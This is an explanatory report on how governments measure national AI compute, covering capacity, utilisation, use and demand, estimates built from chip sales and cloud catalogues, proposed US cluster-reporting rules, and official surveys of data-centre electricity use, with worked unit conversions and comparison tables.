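# Government monitoring of national compute use and demand, and how the figures can be published

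## What governments count when they count compute

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models and other software, together with the hardware that supplies it. Most of it sits in data centres, large buildings full of servers. AI compute comes mainly from accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Developers use these chips for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Governments have measured electricity, freight and steel for generations, but they started measuring compute later and still count it in several ways that produce figures that cannot be added together.

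Several parts of government want the figures. Electricity planners need to know how much power new data centres will draw, where and by what year, because power lines take a long time to build. A ministry considering a public supercomputer needs to know what compute its researchers and firms can already use and what they lack. Statistical offices have to include spending on compute in the national accounts. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom, according to *AI data centers*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI. Officials trying to anticipate how AI will develop also want to know which companies have enough compute to build the most capable models.

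### The case for counting

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic made an early argument for this last use in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI, which means gathering information that reduces their uncertainty about it, and to monitor it by repeating the measurements to show changes. Compute was one item on a long list that also covered tests for bias and counts of research papers. They wanted governments to track what share of computing resources, and of the means to produce them, each actor controls. They reasoned that, for language models at least, the computing power that goes into a system directly affects how much good or harm it can do, so tracking where large amounts of compute go would give early notice of who was about to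 build something powerful. Without such monitoring, they predicted, companies would increasingly know things that governments did not, and private interests would fund measurements that suited themselves.

Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to seek corporate information that an ordinary customer could not get. That limit works for testing a face-recognition product but much less well for measuring compute, since a cloud company's customers cannot see how many chips the company owns or how busy they are.

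Clark later co-chaired an expert group on AI compute at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. In the OECD's *Measuring compute capacity*, the group's forerunner reported that many governments knew neither what compute their countries had nor what they needed. It suggested this was partly because officials mistook AI compute for ordinary office IT that a department can order. *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (OECD, 2023) then concluded that "no country today has sufficient data on" its AI compute capacity, or a targeted plan for it. It set out three questions for governments: how much AI compute does the country have, how much does it need, and how does it compare with others?

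The expert group also ran a survey, which received 118 complete responses. Only 27% of respondents said they measured their AI compute capacity; 31% did not measure it, and 20% did not know whether they did. The survey went to people with some expertise in the subject, so ordinary firms were probably less likely to measure their capacity. A national total depends on figures from individual organisations, and in 2022 many of them had none. Those that did were often unwilling to share them. The OECD noted that a handful of hardware, software and cloud companies dominate the market, and that some data on supply and demand count as commercial secrets.

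### Capacity, utilisation, use and demand

"How much compute" can mean four different quantities, which are easy to confuse in published figures. They are like four measures of a power station: how much electricity it could generate, how much of that capacity it uses, how much it generates in a year, and how much customers would have bought.

Capacity is the most computing that installed hardware could do, whether or not anyone is using it. The number of machines is a poor measure of it. In November 2022, China had 32% of the machines on the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and the United States had 25%. But when the OECD added up the speeds those machines had reached on the list's standard test, the United States had 44% of the total and China had 11%. Even this measure is incomplete, because entry to the list is voluntary. Estimates of capacity also depend on whether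 chips are counted when they are sold or when they enter service. Epoch AI estimated that chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which analysts use as a standard unit, but that only the equivalent of about 16 million were in operation. The difference is based on an assumption that chips enter service a quarter of a year after they are sold, and a longer delay would widen it.

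Utilisation is the share of capacity in use over a period, and the figure is hard to interpret without a definition of "in use". A chip may be counted as in use when a customer has rented it or when it is running a job. Utilisation can also be measured as the arithmetic a chip does as a share of the most it could do. A chip that is rented and running a job for a full hour can have 100% utilisation by the first two measures and 40% by the third.

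Use over a period is capacity multiplied by utilisation and time. It is an amount, such as the number of operations done in a year, whereas capacity is a rate. Mixing up the two produces large disagreements between estimates. Our World in Data, a publisher of research and statistics on global problems, compares two estimates of global data centre electricity use. The series from the Energy Institute and S&P Global is much higher than the one from the International Energy Agency (IEA). S&P starts from installed capacity and assumes how often it runs, while the IEA tries to estimate consumption more directly. The S&P series also includes cryptocurrency mining, so assumptions about utilisation may not explain the whole gap.

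Demand is the compute that people would use, at a given price, if they could get it. Usage figures capture only the part of demand that is met. In the OECD's survey, 52% of respondents reported trouble getting enough AI compute, but when asked about the main barrier, 44% named cost and only 13% availability. Whether a researcher who cannot afford the going rate counts as unmet demand depends on the price assumed, and that assumption is central for a ministry that might subsidise compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes how, when demand outruns supply, the best models become more expensive and everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones. Data centres would then report full use, but their figures would not show what those users had wanted instead.

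The OECD uses "need" to mean the compute a country would require to carry out its own AI strategy. A government can easily state a need that nobody in the country would pay for.

### Where the machine stands, who owns it, who uses it

A national figure also requires a rule for which compute counts as national. At Sines, on the Portuguese coast, the British company Nscale owns the AI hardware in a data centre and Microsoft uses it, according to Epoch AI's site records. These chips are Portuguese by location, British by ownership and American by use, unless the users are taken to be Microsoft's customers, who may be anywhere. The site held the equivalent of about 32,000 H100s in April 2026 and is due to hold about 470,000 by late 2027, so the choice of rule will soon make a large difference to Portugal's total. The Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates has a local owner, G42, and an American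 user, OpenAI, so its compute is Emirati by location and ownership but American by use. At New Carlisle in Indiana, Amazon owns the hardware and Anthropic uses it, so the compute is American under all three rules.

A company's share of compute can look very different depending on whether governments count ownership or use. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s and Anthropic 1.19 million. An official who tried to follow Whittlestone and Clark's advice by keeping a register of owners would have missed both companies.

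"User" is the hardest of the three to define. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own cloud services, while Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales and books all the revenue. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft until 2026, OpenAI received a fifth of the revenue from such sales and paid none of the computing bill. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows each company's own accounting and estimates that this choice may change the totals by 10 to 25%.

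The OECD left each country to decide what counts as domestic compute, and no single definition would serve every purpose. Grid planners need to know where the compute is located. Location is also the easiest to observe from outside, which is why the OECD's later count of cloud regions relies on it. Ownership matters to a government worried about who could cut off a service. Use matters most for productivity statistics, because a country with hardly any data centres may still run much of its economy on compute rented from abroad. If a table counts domestic data centres by location but foreign cloud services by use, two countries will both count the same chips.

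### Units, and what each one misses

The simplest unit to count is the accelerator, but an old chip then counts the same as a new one. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the accelerators that Google designs for itself, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power in those shipments doubled.

FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that hardware can do in a second, corrects for this. A PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second and an EFLOPS is 10^18. But the figure depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a total that does not state the precision can be wrong by a factor of two. Peak FLOP/s also ignores memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a model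 can answer requests. Epoch AI calculated that over a recent year the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times, while its capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times.

Megawatts are the measure that matters for the grid, and data centre operators know their figures well. But a megawatt figure may cover the chips alone, all the computing equipment (IT power capacity), or the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of the chips by 2.5 to get that of the whole data centre. The ratio of a site's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment is called power usage effectiveness (PUE).

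Kilowatt-hours measure energy over a period, so they are a measure of use, and official electricity surveys collect them. They track computing only loosely. According to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, GPUs can take 50 to 60% of the energy in a very large data centre, and the rest goes to networks, cooling, lighting and so on. Electricity meters also don't separate AI from other uses. The OECD cites a study by Google in which machine learning accounted for less than 15% of the company's energy use in 2019–21, though that share is surely out of date.

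Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that models read and write. Counting them comes closer to measuring what customers receive, and China publishes national totals. But training a model adds nothing to the count of tokens that customers buy, and a large model does far more arithmetic per token than a small one. Even the number of tokens a single GPU produces varies with how many requests it serves at once, as the technology news site Tom's Hardware explains in an article on a benchmark for AI chips.

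Statistical offices handle money better than any other unit, but spending figures mix quantity with price. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Yet at the end of that year it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity measured in power, 1.4 gigawatts against 1.9. The 1.4 figure comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, so some of the mismatch may come from OpenAI misjudging its rival's capacity. Epoch AI also suggests cheaper chips, accounting differences, and late growth as explanations. Growth late in the year would raise December capacity but add little to the year's spending.

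### From megawatts to arithmetic

Since governments mostly hold figures in megawatts, the conversion to computing is worth doing once in full. Take a data centre with 100 MW of IT power and fill it with H100-class accelerators. Each one, with its share of the server and other computing equipment, needs about 1.4 kW, which gives room for about 71,000. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the site has a peak of about 71 EFLOPS. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. If the chips average 40% of their peak, the year's computing is

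71 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 s ≈ 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

The 40% is an assumption, and the result changes in proportion to it. At 8-bit precision, the peak would be about 141 EFLOPS. If the 100 MW covers the whole site, only 59 to 91 MW would be left for computing equipment, assuming a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7, the range Epoch AI allows for. That would be enough for 42,000 to 65,000 accelerators.

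The same building could instead be filled with GB200s, a newer Nvidia accelerator. According to Epoch AI's figures, each GB200 needs about 2.09 kW of IT power and does as much computation as 2.53 H100s.

| 100 MW of IT power, filled with | H100-class | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power per accelerator | 1.4 kW | 2.09 kW |
| Accelerators | 71,000 | 48,000 |
| Peak at 16-bit precision | 71 EFLOPS | 121 EFLOPS |
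| FLOP in a year at 40% of peak | 9 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |

The site's computing has gone up by 70%, with a third fewer accelerators and the same number of megawatts. A government would record no growth at this site if it tracked megawatts, and a decline if it counted chips.

Computing capacity also grows faster than power use across a company's whole fleet. OpenAI disclosed that its compute drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 9.5 times as much, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17 times. Since 2024, the record electrical power for a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months (about 2.3 times a year), and the record computing capacity has doubled every seven months (about 3.3 times a year).

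Megawatts understate the growth in computing, but it is less certain by how much. Epoch AI derived the 17-fold figure from the power figures by assuming that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling, so the two are not independent. Its alternative estimate, which starts from OpenAI's cloud spending, gives a similar result for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million H100-equivalents. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, compared with 384,000 from the power method. The spending estimate implies that OpenAI's computing grew a little over threefold in 2025, about as much as its megawatts. The error ranges are wide enough to allow both estimates, but Epoch AI trusts the power method more because spending over a year is a poor guide to the rate on its last day. A government with the authority to run a survey could avoid most of this guesswork by asking each site which chips it holds as well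 as how many megawatts it has.

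## Estimating capacity from chip sales, cloud regions and company reports

Few governments have asked data centre operators which chips they hold, so most capacity figures come from material that companies publish for other purposes, mainly accounts for investors and catalogues for customers. In 2024 the United States proposed to collect figures directly from the owners of the largest clusters, but the plan did not go ahead after the presidency changed.

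### From revenue to chips

A handful of companies design nearly all the leading accelerators, so it is easier to count chips when the designers sell them than to look for them later in thousands of buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, takes this approach for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon, but leaves out smaller designers. These companies seldom disclose how many chips they sell, but Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. Epoch AI estimates how much of that revenue came from each chip model, then divides each amount by an average price to estimate the number sold.

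In its financial year from February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia took in $102.3 billion in compute revenue. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of such revenue comes from hardware, and the midpoint, 97%, would be about $99 billion. Around 13% of that hardware revenue came from the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls, and $11 billion came from the first chips of the newer Blackwell generation. That leaves about $75 billion for the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory. The prices below are midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges.

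| Nvidia, February 2024 to January 2025 | H100 and H200 | H20 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $75 billion | $13 billion | $11 billion |
| Average price | $28,200 | $12,200 | $37,000 |
| Chips | 2.7 million | 1.1 million | 0.3 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 0.15 | 2.53 |
| H100-equivalents | 2.7 million | 0.16 million | 0.75 million |

The total is about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, or 3,600 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. The H20s make up a quarter of the chips but less than a twentieth of the computing power. The data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which come from a fuller quarter-by-quarter model, add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s in calendar 2024, nearly the same as the estimate here for those chips.

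Price is the weakest input because Nvidia publishes no price list for these chips. Epoch AI pieces prices together from press reports and analysts' estimates, and its range for an H100 in 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000. At those prices, $75 billion buys between 2.3 million and 3.0 million chips. Some of the revenue also comes from the rest of the server, which makes each chip look more expensive than it was.

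Estimating the number of Google's TPUs takes more steps, because Google buys them through Broadcom, which arranges production. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of revenue from AI semiconductors in its 2024 financial year. Epoch AI takes the 65 to 70% that came from custom accelerators, subtracts the roughly $1 billion that Meta said it spent with Broadcom, and attributes the remaining $7 to 7.5 billion to Google. It then estimates the price of a chip from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. For the TPU v7, this method gives a median price of $12,000, but one semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

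### How far out the estimates can be

Companies occasionally disclose figures that can be used to check these estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its overestimate of Hoppers and underestimate of Blackwells partly cancel in the total number of chips. They cancel less in total computing power, because a Blackwell has about two and a half times the computing power of a Hopper, but Epoch AI's total would still be only about 7% too low.

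Amazon's chips were harder to estimate because the company does not separately report revenue from Trainium, its in-house accelerator. Epoch AI relied on analysts' estimates and on evidence, including satellite images, about two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic. In early January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that shipments had passed 2 million, according to a note in its data last edited on 28 January. On 5 February Amazon told investors that 1.4 million of the chips had "landed".

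The estimate was about 1.8 times too high, a larger error than Epoch AI usually allows for. Most of its 90% ranges extend to about 1.5 times above or below the central figure. Epoch AI describes its Nvidia estimates as the most secure and its Trainium estimates as the least, so the reliability of a country's figure will depend on whose chips it has bought. Amazon's own number was also ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or running, and the number could have described either the end of December or early February. Epoch AI suggests that these doubts could add about 10% uncertainty in either direction.

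Estimates for Chinese chips differ even more. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Huawei Ascend accelerators, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department 200,000. Epoch AI suspects that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

Peak FLOP/s has weaknesses as a measure of capacity, and these add to the errors in counting chips. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about half of the world's 8-bit computing capacity but 73% of its estimated capacity to run AI agents, according to the Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore differ a good deal in how many agents they can run if one bought its chips later. The agent measure is also theoretical. When Epoch AI checked it with a real model,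 Kimi K3, a system of recent Nvidia chips delivered about half the calculated output.

### Retired chips

Cumulative sales overstate the installed stock, because some chips have broken or been replaced. Epoch AI makes no explicit deduction for this, arguing that the effect is small while sales grow so fast. Its data support that argument. The chips it records for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Even if all of those older chips had been scrapped, the total would fall by only 8%. Many are probably still running, since Epoch AI puts a typical lifespan at three to six years.

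The argument depends on how fast sales grow. If cumulative sales multiply by *g* each year, chips more than *L* years old make up a share *g*^(−*L*) of all those ever sold. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold growth, chips more than four years old are under 3% of the total. At 1.5-fold growth they would be 20%, and an office that ignored retirements would report a lot of capacity that no longer existed, so it would have to start asking owners what they had switched off.

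### Why sales say little about countries

A company's accounts show what it sold, but not necessarily where the machines went. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the servers that contain Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia's direct customer is often a middleman. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to the largest US cloud companies, to Elon Musk's xAI and to Chinese customers. This is possible because large buyers discuss their purchases with investors and the press. All other chips go into a category called "Other", for which Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown. A ministry in a mid-sized country would find the country's capacity split between "Other" and the worldwide totals of American firms.

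Trade records can fill part of the gap. In October 2026 Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz used customs data to estimate that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Their estimates appear in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But according to the World Trade Atlas, customs codes for processors and computers do not distinguish accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, so analysts have to infer which shipments were AI servers.

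Traders also have reasons to hide what they ship. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, although the trade figures alone cannot show what the servers contained. A national estimate that ignored the gap would count those servers as capacity in Malaysia.

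Because of such gaps, the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to estimate China's compute in two ways. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every chip that Chinese buyers could have procured by any route, and a companion article works backwards from the compute that China's models would need. Both approaches still require deciding what counts as Chinese. ChinaTalk estimates that foreign data centres renting to Chinese firms supply about two-fifths of China's AI compute, all of which a count of chips on Chinese soil would miss. Epoch AI leaves rented foreign compute out of its smuggling estimates because the chips never crossed the border.

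Another way to locate chips is to list individual clusters from news reports and company announcements. This gives exact locations but covers little of the total. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) captured only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used such data to compare countries, but they had to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

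### Reading the cloud catalogues

Cloud companies tell customers where their chips are, because distance slows down a service and some data cannot legally leave a country. A customer usually chooses a "cloud region", a group of data centres in one area, and then picks from the machines available there. Anyone who opens an account can see the regions and the machines each one offers.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used these catalogues to take a country-by-country census of cloud compute in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues developed the method for the OECD in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025). They select providers by market share, and the nine on their list account for more than 70% of global spending on public cloud services. They list every region these providers operate and use the companies'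 websites and customer interfaces to record which accelerators each region offers. They then group the regions by country and classify each country by whether its chips can both train and run advanced models, only run them, or do neither.

A 2023 pilot covering six providers found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. Of these regions, 101 were in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD members had public cloud compute suitable for training advanced models, and four more had chips suitable only for running them. The other 21 of the OECD's 38 members had no public AI compute on their territory. A later census of nine providers counted 225 regions, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had accelerators, and 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training. The difference between the two counts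 does not measure growth, because the later census covered more providers.

The OECD now collects the data automatically. Its software queries the interfaces through which customers' own programs order machines, and works at the level of the availability zone, a subdivision of a region that may contain one or several data centres. The OECD puts each chip into one of four tiers:

| Tier | What the chips can do | Examples |
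|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train, fine-tune and run models | Nvidia A100, H100 and B300; AWS Trainium2 |
| 2 | Fine-tune and run models | Nvidia V100 and L4 |
| 3 | Run models only | Nvidia T4; AWS Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia Tesla P4 and M60 |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. A zone's tier is that of the best chip it offers, and the site publishes the share of each country's zones in each tier.

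These data record which types of chip are present but, as the OECD states, not how many, because providers do not publish quantities. A zone with a few dozen A100s and a zone with 100,000 B300s are both tier 1, even though an A100 has about an eighth of the computing power of a recent Blackwell chip. The shares can also mislead. A country with a single zone that offers one A100 scores 100% for tier 1, while a country with twenty zones, half of them full of the latest chips, scores 50%.

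The census and the sales data can rank countries in opposite orders. TIME reported that the 2024 census found more regions with GPUs in China than in the United States, while estimates from customs records give the United States about seven times as much compute as China. The same census found eight American regions offering H100s and no Chinese ones, but this shows only that no provider advertised an H100 in China. A firm with smuggled chips would be unlikely to list them publicly.

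The catalogues also leave out government supercomputers and private clusters, and private clusters hold much of the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 714,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, half of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had. The catalogues show only that some Amazon zones offer Trainium2 for rent. The automated version covers fewer companies than the working paper. It includes Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the Swiss firm Exoscale, and China's Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, and the OECD plans to add others, including Oracle.

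The method is better suited to showing whether a small firm or a university can rent a suitable chip inside its own country than to estimating national capacity. The OECD chose public clouds partly because they are open to such users. But a listed chip may be sold out, and the catalogues don't include waiting times.

### Whose compute is on the territory?

The catalogues can also be used to compare where compute is located with who owns it. In *人工智能计算主权*, a paper on AI "compute sovereignty", Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu did this for nine providers and added a third level, the nationality of the companies that made the chips. They found that a country can do well on one level and badly on another.

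Capacity is counted by territory because a state has the legal power to inspect, regulate or shut down a building within its borders. Ownership gives a different kind of control, since both the United States and China can compel their own companies to hand over data stored abroad. The chip's maker matters for future supply because the maker's home government can restrict exports. Hawkins and colleagues also note that attracting foreign data centres makes a country's supply more secure but uses its energy, water and land.

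### Asking the companies

Direct reports could supply numbers, which catalogues omit, and locations, which sales figures omit. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to require such reports. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster would have to report its location and computing power. Developers of the most powerful models would have to report on their training runs and safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

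In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. The reports would cover training runs of more than 10^26 operations and clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast links between their machines. US companies would have to report any of these activities that were under way or planned within six months. Officials would therefore have learned about some clusters before anyone switched them on, which is impossible with methods that rely on sales or catalogues.

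The cluster threshold was high, at about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit, so the choice of precision would decide whether some sites had to report. A company with ten separate clusters of 30,000 H100s could have owned 300,000 chips without reaching the threshold at either precision. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to cross the thresholds. That would have kept the work manageable, but it would have produced a list of the biggest clusters rather than a measure of national capacity. Publishing a total would also have been risky, because with so few companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn something about the rest.

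Critics objected that Congress had not meant the Defense Production Act to support a standing survey of a civilian industry. The courts never had to decide whether this objection applied to the rule, because President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025 and the department did not issue a final rule.

No general federal duty to report large clusters appears to have replaced it by late 2026. In November the Commerce Department issued a chip export rule that requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and limits how much compute companies may rent to Chinese firms without permission. Licence applications should give officials some record of what goes to those five countries, but the rental limits do not apply inside the United States, where most of the compute is. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House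 official Chris McGuire argued that the government should at least be able to see purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars anywhere in the world, and said this was a matter for a later rule.

Other laws cover training more than hardware. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law produces an inventory of chips, and a company that rents out a million accelerators without training a large model of its own would meet neither threshold.

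### Coverage, cost and double counting

| | Chip sales | Cloud catalogues | Direct reports, as proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Most leading accelerators worldwide | Types of chip in large public clouds | US companies' clusters above a high threshold |
| Cost | A small research team | Low once automated | Staff time at each company, and legal powers |
| Timeliness | About a quarter behind, with later revisions | Near-current snapshots | Quarterly, with plans six months ahead |
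| Location | Poor without customs data | Good | Exact |
| Double counting | Low, if owners and users stay separate | Possible when one provider resells another's capacity | Possible when owner and tenant both report |

Existing estimates rely on public documents largely because Epoch AI and the OECD can use them without anybody's permission, whereas a compulsory survey needs a legal basis that lasts longer than one administration. The OECD's working paper, published in October 2025, reports results from 2023, but the OECD can update them whenever it likes by running automatic queries.

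Sales data avoid double counting because they record each chip once, when the designer delivers it. Epoch AI also keeps its figures for owners and users in separate datasets. A government that collected reports from companies could count some chips twice, because the owner of a cluster and the developer that rents all of it could both plausibly claim to possess it. Officials could match the two reports if they asked each company for the site's address and the name of the chips' owner. They could then compare the total for all companies with estimated worldwide sales. If companies reported honestly, the total should not exceed that estimate by much more than its margin of error.

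## Measuring data centre electricity through official surveys

Electricity is easier for a government to measure than chips are. Utilities meter grid-connected data centres for billing, and a kilowatt-hour is the same unit whatever hardware a building contains. Operators also know how much electricity they use, so officials can check their answers against the utilities'. In the United States, the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 allows the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency within the Department of Energy, to demand data from major energy users. This legal basis has remained in force through half a century of changes of government. Even so, EIA acknowledged in November 2026 that no source comprehensively measured data centres' energy use, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

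### The gap in the utilities' returns

Every year, companies that distribute electricity report their sales and prices to EIA on Form EIA-861. They sort their customers into four classes: residential, commercial, industrial and transport. A data centre usually falls into the commercial class, along with shops, offices and hospitals. If commercial sales in a state jump, EIA cannot tell from the form how much of the increase went to data centres. A utility generally knows which of its biggest customers run data centres, but the form has no separate line for sales to them.

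Researchers have filled the gap with models. The best-known one is the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Arman Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre. It works from the bottom up. The researchers estimated how many servers of each type were running, using data on shipments and assumptions about how long servers last. They multiplied each number by the average power a server of that type draws, added storage and network equipment, and then multiplied by PUE to include cooling and other overheads:

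annual electricity = (number of machines × average power × 8,760 hours, summed over all types) × PUE.

For example, a million servers that average 400 watts, in buildings with a PUE of 1.4, would use

10^6 × 0.4 kW × 8,760 h × 1.4 ≈ 4.9 × 10^9 kWh,

or 4.9 terawatt-hours (TWh). If the true average were 500 watts, the answer would be a quarter higher. Average power is hard to pin down because servers seldom run at the maximum on their label.

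Berkeley's total for 2023 was about 176 TWh, or 4.4% of US electricity, excluding cryptocurrency mining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The total includes companies' internal data centres, telecoms facilities, colocation sites (where several firms rent space for their own machines) and hyperscale sites, according to ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a think-tank paper in favour of more disclosure. The Department of Energy announced in *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024) that the model also projected consumption would double or triple by 2028.

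In November 2026 a Harvard-led team published an estimate in *Nature Sustainability* based on buildings instead of servers. Gianluca Guidi and colleagues found the locations and footprints of 403 hyperscale data centres and converted the sites' power capacity into probable electricity use, according to Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*. The result was about 82 TWh a year. TechRadar's *So much for green AI* gives a range of 68 to 99 TWh for May 2024 to April 2025. A total of 82 TWh a year is equivalent to a constant draw of 9.4 GW, or about 23 MW per site.

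Like S&P's global series, this estimate is calculated from capacity and an assumed load. A site with 40 MW of capacity would use 175 gigawatt-hours a year at an average load of 50%, and 245 at 70%.

The Harvard team's later estimate of 82 TWh covers much less of the American data centre sector than the earlier estimate of 176 TWh, so the difference between them does not show that consumption fell. The later study leaves out ordinary company data centres, most colocation sites, any hyperscale site the team could not verify, and sites that run on their own off-grid gas supply. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, from EPRI, a research institute funded by the electricity industry, puts all data centres at 4 to 5% of US electricity use today, compared with about 2% for the sites in the Harvard study.

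### Two percentages for Virginia

Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Two figures for their share of electricity sales are measured against different totals, so they can look incompatible. The 142 Virginia sites in the Harvard study used the equivalent of 15.5% of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, has estimated that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold last year.

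The two figures differ partly in their numerators. Dominion can count every data centre it bills, including small ones, while the Harvard team counted only hyperscale sites it could confirm. Dominion's figure is also more recent, and the industry is growing quickly in the state.

The denominators also differ, because the 15.5% is a share of sales by all utilities in Virginia and the 28% is a share of Dominion's sales alone. If Dominion made 70% of the state's electricity sales, for example, its data centre customers would account for 0.28 × 70% = 19.6% of the state total. The gap with the Harvard figure would then shrink from 12.5 percentage points to about 4. Data centres that buy from other utilities would add to the 19.6%.

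In Oregon, the sites the Harvard team studied used the equivalent of 18.6% of state electricity sales, while an analysis presented to the state estimated the data centre share at about 23% in 2025. Both are shares of the state's electricity, so differences in coverage and timing probably explain most of the gap. The same analysis linked data centres to about 96% of the growth in Oregon's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025. The reliability of that figure matters to regulators deciding who should pay for new power lines.

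### From pilots to Form EIA-872

EIA first tried to survey a computing industry in 2024, when it used emergency authority to start a survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose sites are a specialised type of data centre. According to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*, EIA stopped the survey after two mining companies sued, claiming it was rushed and invasive.

Tristan Abbey, who became EIA's administrator in September 2025, took a slower approach. On 25 March 2026, EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies, using web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies operating data centres there and planned to ask each about at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, the site itself, servers and cooling.

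On the same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Abbey asking for a stronger measure, a compulsory annual survey of data centres and other large electricity users (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They wanted data on hourly, annual and peak consumption, the prices companies paid, and the cost of grid upgrades and how customers shared it. They also asked how much energy AI servers used compared with general cloud computing, and recommended that EIA make the information public.

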